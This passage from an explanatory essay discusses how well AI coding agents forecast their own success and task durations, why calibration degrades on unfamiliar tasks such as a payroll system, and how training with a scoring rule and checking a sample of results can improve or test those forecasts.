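People are often overconfident too, but none of these studies had programmers forecast their own success on the same tasks. Barkan and colleagues say this would be expensive for long coding tasks. They cite two studies that compare models with people. Cash and others had both answer trivia questions and interpret hand-drawn pictures, and the models' forecasts were usually about as accurate as people's, or more accurate. Xu and others found that the models' calibration depended less on a question's difficulty than people's did.

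Comparing the models with the average person may also set too low a standard. Barkan and colleagues cite evidence that a small fraction of people are quite well calibrated, and a company choosing someone to approve risky work would probably want one of them.

People tend to underestimate how long a job will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that agents mostly overestimate it. In an early experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 forecast an average of 99 minutes and took 85, while GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes and took 17.5. Both models forecast roughly an hour and a half for most tasks, and Opus's average was closer because it happened to work at about that speed. On its short runs, Opus's forecasts were as far off as GPT-5.5's.

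### When the task is unfamiliar

Calibration depends on the tasks used to measure it. If a weather forecaster moves to a desert and keeps announcing a 30% chance of rain, her forecast will be too high, even if it was accurate where she worked before.

The same can happen to a coding agent that a company has tested on its web shop. Suppose the agent forecasts 80% for a typical request there and succeeds 80% of the time. The company then gives it the payroll system, where the rules for overtime exist only in the head of a woman in accounts. The requests look much the same, so the agent may still forecast 80% while succeeding at only 40%. A high forecast is least trustworthy when the agent doesn't know what makes the new task different. (A familiar subject is no guarantee either, as the psychiatric triage test showed, with high confidence in all 23 missed emergencies.)

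Kadavath and colleagues found a version of this problem in 2022. A model that had learned to predict which questions it could answer carried that skill over only partly to other kinds of task, and its predictions there were poorly calibrated. Barkan's results with contracts suggest that even repeated failure in a new situation may not be enough to correct a model's forecasts.

Training can help, at least on tasks with a clear result. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model's stated confidence at each step according to how the whole task turned out:

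$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

Here *c* is the stated probability of success, and *Y* is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent with a 22% chance of success receives an average reward of 0.53 if it states 77%, but 0.83 if it states 22%. The average reward is highest when the agent states its true probability of success.

In simulated household tasks, this reduced the average gap between confidence and results from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Yang and colleagues also found that the self-assessment they trained carried over to the new subjects and datasets they tried. That is encouraging, but their models had at most 14 billion parameters, and accurate self-assessment on some new datasets doesn't guarantee the same on the payroll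 system.

Before relying on the forecasts, the company can check them against a few results from the new system. If the agent forecasts an 80% chance of success for each of 20 payroll requests and only 8 succeed, bad luck is very unlikely to be the reason. An agent with a true 80% chance on each request would have 8 or fewer successes only about once in 10,000 such tests.

Someone in accounts can test an agent's forecast that it will get overtime payments right by checking the payments. It would be much harder to test a forecast that the agent's advice about a brother's restaurant had an 80% chance of being good, because nobody could mark 20 pieces of such advice as easily.
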